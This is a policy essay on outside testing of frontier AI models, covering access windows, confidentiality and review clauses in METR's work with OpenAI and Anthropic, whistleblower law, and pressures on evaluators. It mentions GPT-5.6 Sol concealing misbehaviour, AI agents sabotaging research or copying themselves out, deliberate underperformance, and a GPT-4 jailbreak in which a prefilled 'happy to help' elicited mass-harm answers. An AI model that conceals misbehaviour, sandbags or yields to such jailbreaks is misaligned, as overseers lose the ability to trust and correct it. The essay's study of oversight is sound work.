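| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November | Preliminary results before, on 14 November | miclchen |
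| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | — | Testing began 11 days before | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | — | Testing before | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 (partners only) | METR | "Limited" window in March | Early version | Testing before | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | Testing ended 2 weeks before | miclchen |
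| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (partners only at first) | METR | — | Final checkpoint | Report on the same day | METR |

METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its deployment and published a summary on 22 September 2026, according to METR's list of updates.

OpenAI gave METR more time during 2025 than in 2024, so access windows have not shrunk steadily. The documented windows for Anthropic's models were mostly about a week or less, and Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Developers often do not disclose how long evaluators had, so these cases may not be typical.

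### How common outside testing was in 2024

In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch concluded from companies' disclosures that they made little use of outside testing before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The blog found only one recent case of a company giving an evaluator early access, Google DeepMind's sharing with UK AISI, which it considered minimal. It did not count the more common practice of asking experts to spend around ten hours each looking for faults, whereas specialist evaluators had, by its estimate, spent about 10,000 hours building their tests.

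The author corrected the post after a reader pointed out that it had overlooked Gemini 1.5 Pro. Outside groups had tested a February 2024 checkpoint of that model for "a number of weeks" and could turn its safety filters down or off.

Other commenters discussed why access was so rare. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant engineering support. A commenter who appeared to have worked on METR's side said that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems while METR needed a steady connection, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. He thought giving access was easy once the system was in place, and proposed that whenever ten people at a company could use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too. Another commenter had heard from someone at an AI company that outside evaluators were slow and worse than the company at getting the best out of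 a model. A member of SecureBio wrote that the organisation wanted to test models before release but would have to arrange it with each company unless the US government required access.

Outside testing before release has since become much more common. By December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had jointly tested a version of o1 before its release, and US AISI's successor, CAISI, now tests Anthropic's models too. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The more pressing complaints now are about how many days evaluators get and which version they test.

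### Models already in use inside the company

All these windows count back from a model's release. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing just before release can be too late. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, whereas cars and toys mainly endanger customers, so testing them just before sale makes sense. Thieves could steal the model's weights, or an employee could misuse it. A model working as an agent could also sabotage research or copy itself to outside hardware. If staff have already been using the model for months, a test in the last fortnight before launch cannot prevent harm that occurred during those months.

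METR added that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can take a model off its API, but the weights can still be stolen. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones before wide internal use. It also asked for stronger security, monitoring of internal use, more disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. It still wanted companies to run pre-deployment evaluations, which it considered probably necessary to guard against outside misuse such as cybercrime.

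Events in 2026 have strengthened the argument against requiring outside tests only before general release. OpenAI learned of some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal misbehaviour while using the model internally. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so such a rule would never have applied to that model.

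METR now favours periodic assessments of a whole company. The evaluator studies the strongest models in use at the company, including unreleased ones, as well as what staff use them for and whether the company's monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as "much more promising" for judging the risk of misaligned AI than assessing one model at its release. METR wrote the report for its supporters and would carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. Still, the approach frees evaluators from the launch schedule, which caused most of the problems described above.

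It also leaves gaps between assessments. METR ran its first such exercise, which led to the Frontier Risk Report, in February and March 2026, and the next from August to October. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. Unless the assessments become much more frequent, evaluators will still need to test important new models one by one, preferably before a company's own staff start using them widely.

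## What do non-disclosure and review clauses let evaluators publish?

An evaluator with deep, timely access may still be unable to tell the public what it found. What it can publish depends mainly on two parts of its contract with the developer. The NDA defines which information is confidential, and the review clause sets out what the developer may do with a draft.

### From full secrecy to free publication

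Under the most restrictive contracts, the evaluator can report only to the developer. The developer can withhold unwelcome findings, and the public may never learn that a test took place. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude came close to this. METR later explained that all of it was under NDA, without "any right or responsibility to disclose our findings" outside the companies, and that nobody should think METR had audited either model. METR did publish a report on the two models in March 2023, and OpenAI mentioned the tests in GPT-4's system card, but the terms would have allowed the companies to keep the results to themselves.

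If the evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, the developer can block an unwelcome finding, delay it until it no longer matters, or ask for softer wording in return for consent. Readers of an approved report can't tell whether anything is missing unless the evaluator is free to tell them.

A redaction right covers only particular facts, so the evaluator can still publish an unwelcome conclusion, though perhaps without the evidence for it. Readers learn about such gaps through a separate right, limits disclosure, which lets the evaluator tell them what it could not see or publish. METR had this right for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic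 risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but published its view that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can still use a redaction right to withhold a lot from readers, as Anthropic did when it removed most of the key evidence from METR's other assessment that month.

Advance notice for comment lets the developer object to the text but not control it. The evaluator sends a draft, waits an agreed time for the developer to point out errors or leaks, and then decides for itself what to change. It can publish findings the developer dislikes, perhaps alongside the developer's reply, and anything it leaves out is its own choice. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker similar notice. An evaluator with inside information might, however, publish a secret without recognising it as one. None of METR's partnerships described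 below gave it this much freedom.

Evaluators can publish freely without a contract with the developer. For example, the developers of the models could not remove anything from the three DeepSeek and Qwen reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but they also told METR nothing about how they had trained the models or what they had seen in internal use.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

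OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, according to the "note on independence" in each report. METR explains in the footnotes how much power this gave OpenAI.

In the footnote for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk based on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on information since made public. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR also described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. It said the review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other change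 it considered problematic.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, used almost the same words, so OpenAI's formal power apparently stayed the same between the two reports. METR's protection was an informal understanding, which OpenAI could have abandoned without breaking the contract.

For GPT-5, readers know roughly what METR cut. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts in a reply on LessWrong:

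- further details and exact wording from the assurance checklist;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some background on an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025.

Sato added that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. There is no reason to doubt this, but the cuts do make those conclusions harder to check. METR's view that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose rested partly on the checklist and partly on the model's reasoning, and the cuts removed some of both.

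In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could say that confidential information from OpenAI had affected its view, but not what the information was. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, METR extended the past trend in time horizons, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally for 60 days before the release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR settled on a more cautious limit of 20 hours, still below the level it considered dangerous. It also published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, but for the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, the summary includes only the fact that OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR said this information made it more confident in the limit, but readers can't judge whether that added confidence was justified.

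### The terms OpenAI has published

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers on 19 November 2025, the same day as METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and their wording differs enough that they probably come from more than one agreement. The main terms are:

- Testers may publish their work for non-commercial research if it reveals no confidential information and they submit it "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".
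- Confidential information includes any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date. It also includes the model's outputs and whatever the tester discovers by using it.
- "The terms and conditions of this Agreement" are themselves confidential.
- In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which remain covered for as long as they are trade secrets.
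- Testers may disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

The definition of an unreleased model probably has the largest effect. Once OpenAI launches a model, this definition no longer makes findings about the launched version confidential. Findings about an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards stay confidential, because OpenAI normally doesn't release those versions. Findings about a model that OpenAI judged too dangerous to release would also stay confidential, although the public might have the strongest interest in them. When METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, only selected partners had the model. If METR's contract used this definition, the whole evaluation was still confidential that day, and METR needed OpenAI's permission to publish any of it.

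The excerpts differ on what a tester can publish without approval. One exempts research results from a generally available version, which fits METR's statement that it could freely publish such material. Another requires approval before any publication.

In these excerpts, OpenAI sets no limit on its grounds for refusing approval. It says separately that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer is well placed to catch an evaluator's mistakes, but "factual accuracy" is a wider ground than the one METR described. A company could treat a disagreement over whether a model was scheming or merely confused as a question of fact. The excerpts also contain no exception for an evaluator that wants to warn the public or a regulator about a serious danger.

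Still, OpenAI deserves credit for publishing excerpts of terms that are confidential under its contracts. Without the excerpts, outsiders would have to rely on what OpenAI allowed its testers to reveal.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has often reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. Anthropic can then redact both its own reports and METR's reviews.

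Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR considered the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise the missing evidence on how Opus 4 and 4.1 compared with earlier models, because METR's assessment depended on that evidence. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective computing power,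 but did not publish the estimate.

METR was somewhat more critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Opus 4.6 and was finished in March 2026. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm. METR did not examine whether the report should have included other facts that Anthropic had shared only in private correspondence. Any check on redactions has this weakness, because a developer doesn't need to redact facts that it leaves out of its report.

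Anthropic changed nothing in METR's own text in 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had a general veto over publication, and said it wanted future reviews to allow only redactions.

Under these terms, METR published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff members thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR reminded readers that five of the 16 had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It also revealed that Anthropic had privately admitted problems with the method of one sabotage experiment, which made METR slightly more worried about errors in the others. In the 2025 review,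 METR reported that Anthropic first called the training pressure on its models' reasoning negligible, then rechecked at METR's request and found that it might not have been.

METR was more critical in May 2026, writing in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences.

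The clearest example of an unused veto is METR's review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review states that Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

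METR's short evaluations of new Claude models give readers less information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a first draft, Anthropic had the chance to "review and edit the text", and METR approved the version in Anthropic's system card. METR discloses this but does not mark any edits in the summary. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of its staff. METR (2026) printed the same disclosure with its summary for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) did not publish its observations on Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September, until 9 November. By then it was directing readers to a newer assessment that used much more internal information.

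The table places these evaluations on the scale, starting with the most restrictive terms. It also includes the Frontier Risk Report on four companies, in which METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

| What METR evaluated or reviewed | Published | Developer's power over the text | What METR reported about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | March 2023 | Full secrecy unless the companies agreed otherwise | — |
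| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Publication approval | Cuts to checklist details, reasoning extracts and background |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Publication approval | No change to conclusions or tone; OpenAI's assurances in summary only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Publication approval | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic's report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Publication review under a mutual NDA | None |
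| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Veto and redaction | One minor criticism reworded |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report, misalignment section | October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | September to November 2026 | Anthropic could edit; METR signed off | Any edits unmarked |
| Four companies (Frontier Risk Report) | May 2026 | Redaction right | Notes on the important redactions |
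| Anthropic's August 2026 report, automated R&D section | November 2026 | Redaction right, with limits disclosure | Descriptions of the important redactions |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | February to June 2025 | None | — |

### Why developers want confidentiality

OpenAI argues that NDAs allow it to share non-public information with testers. This is persuasive, because a company that expected an evaluator to publish its training methods would not share them, and METR would have had no checklist answers to summarise.

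The case for secrecy varies with the type of information. Facts about an unreleased product are sensitive mainly until the launch, and OpenAI's definition of an unreleased model partly reflects this. Information that would help an attacker may stay dangerous longer. Anthropic gave public safety as its reason for one of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but METR, which had read the passage, thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. Trade secrets can last indefinitely, and they are the hardest case because some of them, such as how a company trained a model's reasoning, are also evidence about risk.

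METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to review outside reports so that nobody shares sensitive intellectual property by accident. It also supports trying out evaluation methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. For reports like those on OpenAI's models, I think the risk of accidental leaks only justifies letting developers redact sensitive information, not block conclusions.

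A developer could reply that a conclusion can itself reveal a secret, and METR's own confidentiality rules lend this some support. METR asks its staff to avoid remarks such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, except in official communication. It also lists confirming that METR does not have access to something as an easy slip, because this reveals information by exclusion. But an evaluator can usually protect a secret by rewording a sentence, as METR did in March 2026. A developer would need a veto only where no rewording could protect the secret, and such cases are probably rare.

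METR's defence of publication approval also depends on how people use the reports. METR tells readers not to rely on its OpenAI evaluations as formal oversight. But OpenAI says outside assessments "help validate safety claims" and prints summaries of them in its system cards. Publication approval is acceptable for a research pilot, but much harder to accept for a report that the public is supposed to treat as a check on the company.

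### Unused vetoes and unpublished reports

A developer's veto can influence a report even if it is never used, because evaluators who know that a company can stop publication may leave out or soften criticism before the company sees the draft. METR's assurances about its conclusions and tone cover only changes it made in response to a review, so they can't rule this out. METR also uses mock questioning to train new staff not to reveal confidential information. It has good reasons to do this, but staff could also become cautious about criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

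There is no direct evidence that this has happened at METR, and the criticisms it published in March and May 2026 suggest that any effect was limited. METR has also made changes to its drafts easier to follow. Its 2025 review gave only totals, which fell from 17 minor and six significant issues to nine minor and three significant as Anthropic revised its report. In March 2026, METR listed the two significant and six minor issues it had dropped since its first draft, so readers could compare them with Anthropic's revisions. Readers still have no record of what the authors chose to leave out of the first draft.

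Readers also cannot see reports that a developer has blocked. Suppose evaluators complete ten evaluations, two of which find a serious problem, and a developer blocks one of those two. Readers then see nine reports with one serious problem, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. The evaluators could truthfully state in each of the nine that the developer had not changed the text. METR's record of unused vetoes has the same limitation, because it consists of reviews that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

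There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has blocked a METR report. But a contract whose terms are secret, or that allows a silent exit, makes such evidence less likely to emerge. Anthropic partly addressed this in early 2026 by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report. If Anthropic had used its veto, the public would at least have known that a review was missing.

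## When have evaluators said they had no authority to raise concerns publicly?

The clearest statement comes from METR, which said it had no authority to raise concerns publicly when it tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. By the end of May 2024, METR had posted a clarification because some people thought it was an auditor of AI companies, or planned to become one. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said neither provided meaningful oversight.

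METR gave the NDA as one reason for rejecting the word "audit". It also said that there "wasn't any formal expectation it would inform deployment decisions", and that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. On access, it quoted OpenAI's system card. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them. It never had the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Those improvements might have helped with the power-seeking tasks that earlier versions failed. OpenAI wrote that the testers would need the final model and their own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgment.

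METR said it had no "right or responsibility" to disclose its findings. Because it had no duty to disclose them, it could have kept quiet about a serious danger without breaking any rule. And since nobody had agreed to take the results into account, the companies could have ignored a private warning. Lifting the NDA would have let METR speak, but METR could still have chosen silence, and a developer could still have released a model against its advice.

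METR does not describe any particular danger that the NDA kept it from publicising, so the clarification is evidence of the NDA's terms, not of a suppressed finding. The terms explain why METR cared about the word "audit". If the public believes someone has audited a model, it will take the auditor's silence as approval. METR said it wanted outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and that it did not yet have them.

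### A GPT-4 tester who went to the board

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), Nathan Labenz described another early test of GPT-4. OpenAI had given his company, Waymark, a preview of the model in August 2022. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI added him to its red team, a group of about 30 people who tried to make the model misbehave. He worked on the red team for two months without pay.

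The first version would help with almost anything. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that November, Labenz said this version refused when he asked how to kill as many people as possible, but answered once he had started its reply with the words "happy to help". OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce the problem.

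Labenz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release and told OpenAI so. He worried about its successor, because the model's abilities seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI's control over them. He asked whether the company had set conditions for release and how it would control stronger models. Staff told him they had a plan but could not share it. He replied that he felt he had to tell someone above them, and they did not forbid it.

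He then asked a few friends in AI safety for advice, describing the unreleased model's abilities. They put him in touch with a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but never used it. The board member promised to look into his concerns. Soon afterwards the red team's organisers ended his participation. The board member wrote to him that they had learned he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

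Labenz has given two explanations for his removal. In 2023 he reported that the organisers objected to his talking to people outside OpenAI. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that OpenAI dismissed him for going to the board. A company has a much stronger case for stopping testers from describing an unreleased product to their friends than for punishing a report to one of its own directors, whose job is to oversee it. Labenz had done both by the time OpenAI acted, and its reasons are known only from him, so it is hard to say how much each counted.

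He later gave OpenAI a good deal of credit. ChatGPT, which it launched a few weeks later with a weaker model, resisted his old prompts far better than the "safety" version had. When he urged OpenAI to tell its testers more, staff replied that they had learned from the first programme and would do some things differently.

Labenz considered going to the press or a member of Congress but decided to wait, and told the full story only after the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. He said that telling it earlier would have felt like an attack on the company. He does not blame an NDA for the delay, so his case differs from METR's. Labenz raised his concerns with a director, but neither the director nor the staff was obliged to answer him.

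### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

A whistleblower law can stop a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who reports a danger. The most relevant American measures are California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and a federal bill. Both fit employees much better than outside evaluators, and their history may help explain why. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreements existed. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, published by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, recounts how one researcher refused to sign, at the risk of losing shares worth nearly $2 million, and how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then called for a right to warn the public. AIWI says the affair influenced both measures.

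Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The section's text on FindLaw also forbids retaliation. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which *Labor Code section 1107* on Public.Law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules.

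The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That nearly describes an external evaluator's job, but the evaluator is not the developer's employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. The law doesn't cover contractors either, although LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. An embedded evaluator could try the same argument, but it would be weaker if another organisation paid their salary.

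California's older whistleblower law might still protect an evaluator's job at their own organisation if they report a breach of the law to a government agency, but it would not require the developer to keep working with that organisation.

Six senators introduced the federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

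The bill covers more people than SB 53 because it includes independent contractors. But it defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. Labenz had heard that OpenAI paid other members of the GPT-4 red team $100 an hour, so the bill would probably have protected them but not him. METR refuses payment from AI companies, which likewise makes it harder for its staff to claim protection against a developer.

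Being paid would not solve the problem for an organisation such as Apollo. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the organisation's researchers would have a contract with it but not with the developer. The bill would seem to stop the organisation from punishing its researcher, but not stop the developer from punishing either the organisation or the researcher. The table gives the most likely reading of the bill for each kind of person.

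| Who reports the danger | Protected from the developer under SB 53? | Protected from the developer under the federal bill, if passed? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety staff | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's other staff | Only when reporting a breach of the law | Yes |
| A freelance tester whom the developer pays | Generally no | Yes |
| An employee of an outside evaluation organisation | No | No |
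| An unpaid individual tester | No | Probably not |

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work. Congress has expanded whistleblower protections in a similar way before. A 2002 law protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the law also covered contractors' employees.

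The proposal makes sense because evaluators learn about dangers through their access, no matter who pays them. But developers mostly decide whether to grant that access, and some might share less with evaluators who had a legal right to report what they learned. Limiting the rule to serious dangers and to reports made to government would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### What an evaluator can do after finding a danger

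Suppose a researcher at a California nonprofit is testing an unreleased model under terms like the ones OpenAI published in November 2025. She finds that a version without safeguards gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and that the launch version's safeguards sometimes fail to block that help. She tells her contact at the company, which decides that its safeguards are good enough and releases the model.

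An evaluator can normally take a finding to the developer's leadership or board, since she would be giving the company information about its own product. The legal risk is small unless her contract limits whom she may contact, though Labenz's experience suggests that she could still lose her place. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter, but it does not give her the right to use this channel. Her best hope is that the company takes the warning seriously or publishes it, as Anthropic did with Apollo's advice against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

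OpenAI's terms let testers disclose what the law requires, but SB 53 does not require the evaluator to report anything. LawAI notes that the company itself has no duty to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger of this kind. If she voluntarily reports the danger to a regulator, the developer could sue her or the nonprofit for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce an NDA against a good-faith warning about a threat to life, but that would depend on the judge's view of the public interest, and SB 53 would not help her.

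The Office does accept confidential reports from the public through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. However, the portal is for "critical safety incidents", and the provision on CounselStack requires a report to explain why the incident qualifies. For most kinds of incident, some harm must already have happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception. So the law leaves out much of what evaluators are hired to look for, including what the researcher has found, a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used.

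She could write to the attorney general instead. LawAI says that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Her report would be stronger if the developer had publicly misdescribed the risk, because SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If the company had also misled investors, she might go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules forbid anyone from impeding reports to it. Neither option would help much if the company had described the danger honestly and judged it acceptable.

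An unprompted letter to a member of Congress would carry much the same contractual risk as a voluntary report to a regulator. The federal bill would protect such letters only if they came from people it covers. Even an employee might struggle with its wording, which refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could call almost any response appropriate, however weak. In this case, the developer would point to its safeguards.

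A congressional committee could also order the researcher to testify, and OpenAI's terms would probably allow her to answer. Testifying under order is safer for her than volunteering the information, but the committee has to know whom to ask. If the contract makes its own terms confidential, she may not be able to explain why she is waiting for an order.

Giving a journalist the full finding carries the most legal risk for an evaluator, because her results from the version without safeguards stay confidential even after the launch. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even by an employee who sees an imminent danger, and the federal bill does not mention it. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. They acknowledge that this protection would be new in the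 United States. Publishing a working method for making a weapon would be dangerous even if it were legal, but an evaluator can warn the public without including the method.

Once the model is on sale, she can try to reproduce the safeguard failure using an ordinary account. Depending on her contract, she might still need the developer's approval to publish the result. Even with approval, she could show only that the public version sometimes gives dangerous help, and could not reveal how much more the model had done with its safeguards removed.

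## Does the need for future access make evaluators hold back?

Evaluators can have a reason to stay quiet even when their contracts let them publish whatever they like. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research want to test the next model, and the developer decides whether they can, so an evaluator that angers the developer risks losing future access.

### What a harsh report could cost

Suppose an evaluator has just finished testing a model. For each new model, the developer renews the evaluator's access with probability 0.9, and the first refusal is permanent. The evaluator has a 0.9 chance of testing the next model, a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of testing the one after that, and so on. These chances add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the evaluator will test nine more models on average.

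Suppose that a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 0.6, but that later renewals are as likely as before. The evaluator now has a 0.6 chance of getting one more evaluation and the usual nine after it, so it can expect 0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6 more evaluations, instead of the nine it could expect without the harsh report.

How much the evaluator loses depends on how long the developer holds a grudge and how secure the evaluator's access already was. All the numbers in the table are invented.

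| Usual chance of renewal | Chance after a harsh report | Evaluations expected without the report | Evaluations expected with it | Cost of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 once, then 0.9 again | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 every time | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 once, then 0.5 again | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The fear of losing access probably weighs most on the evaluators that developers trust most, because an evaluator whose access is already insecure has little to lose. The most trusted evaluators also usually have the most access.

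An evaluator may hold back without any threat from the developer if it believes a harsh report would hurt its chances of future access. It may do so with good intentions, judging that three more evaluations will protect the public better than one blunt paragraph, and in a particular case it might be right. But an evaluator that reasons this way every time will never publish the blunt paragraph, and its access will then be much less useful to the public.

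Evaluators also have reasons to be candid. A developer that dropped a well-known evaluator soon after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide. Donors and readers value an evaluator for its honesty, so one with a reputation for softness could lose money and influence. An evaluator that works with several developers would lose only part of its work if one of them shut it out. A small evaluator with one client and no public profile has little of this protection.

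### What METR says it left out

The best direct evidence of evaluators holding back comes from METR's account of its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

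No company had the right to approve that report. METR sent all four a draft one week before publication and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It calls these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts that gave companies the right of approval. It also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good working relationships affected the terms and smaller decisions along the way.

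In one of those decisions, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, but this does not rule out extensive redaction.

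METR also admits that it sometimes dropped a criticism of a company if it could not firmly defend the point and the point mattered little to its main conclusions. A careful editor would cut such a claim from any report, so the omissions may have done no harm. But METR does not say whether it held favourable claims to the same standard. If it kept favourable claims that were equally weak, the report would be too kind to the companies, even though METR could defend every cut.

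Finally, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This choice probably hurt readers the most. A business choosing a supplier, or a regulator with few inspectors, would want to know which of the four companies monitors its AI agents worst. A ranking would also have given the company in last place a reason to improve. But four competitors might well have refused to join a study that ranked them, leaving readers with no report.

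METR stands by its claims and conclusions. This is consistent with its admissions, which are about what it left out. Every sentence in the report could be accurate while the report as a whole gives a somewhat rosier picture than METR's staff had in private. But an evaluator that was completely intimidated would probably not have published the admissions.

A reader commenting on METR's online summary concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right for a voluntary study in early 2026. METR could not have done the work without the companies, but any of them could have kept building and selling models without METR.

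### Companies that leave without a trace

A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report, and METR would not have told anyone that it had left. Letting companies leave secretly can bias a report even if the evaluator is completely candid about those that stay.

Withdrawals can bias a study in the same way as blocked reports. In a hypothetical study, 20% of the companies have a serious safety problem. If half of those companies left after seeing the evaluator's private findings, and no others left, only 11% of the remaining companies would have one. If a quarter of the companies without a problem also left for unrelated reasons, such as being busy, the figure would be 14%. The bias would disappear only if companies with and without problems left at the same rate.

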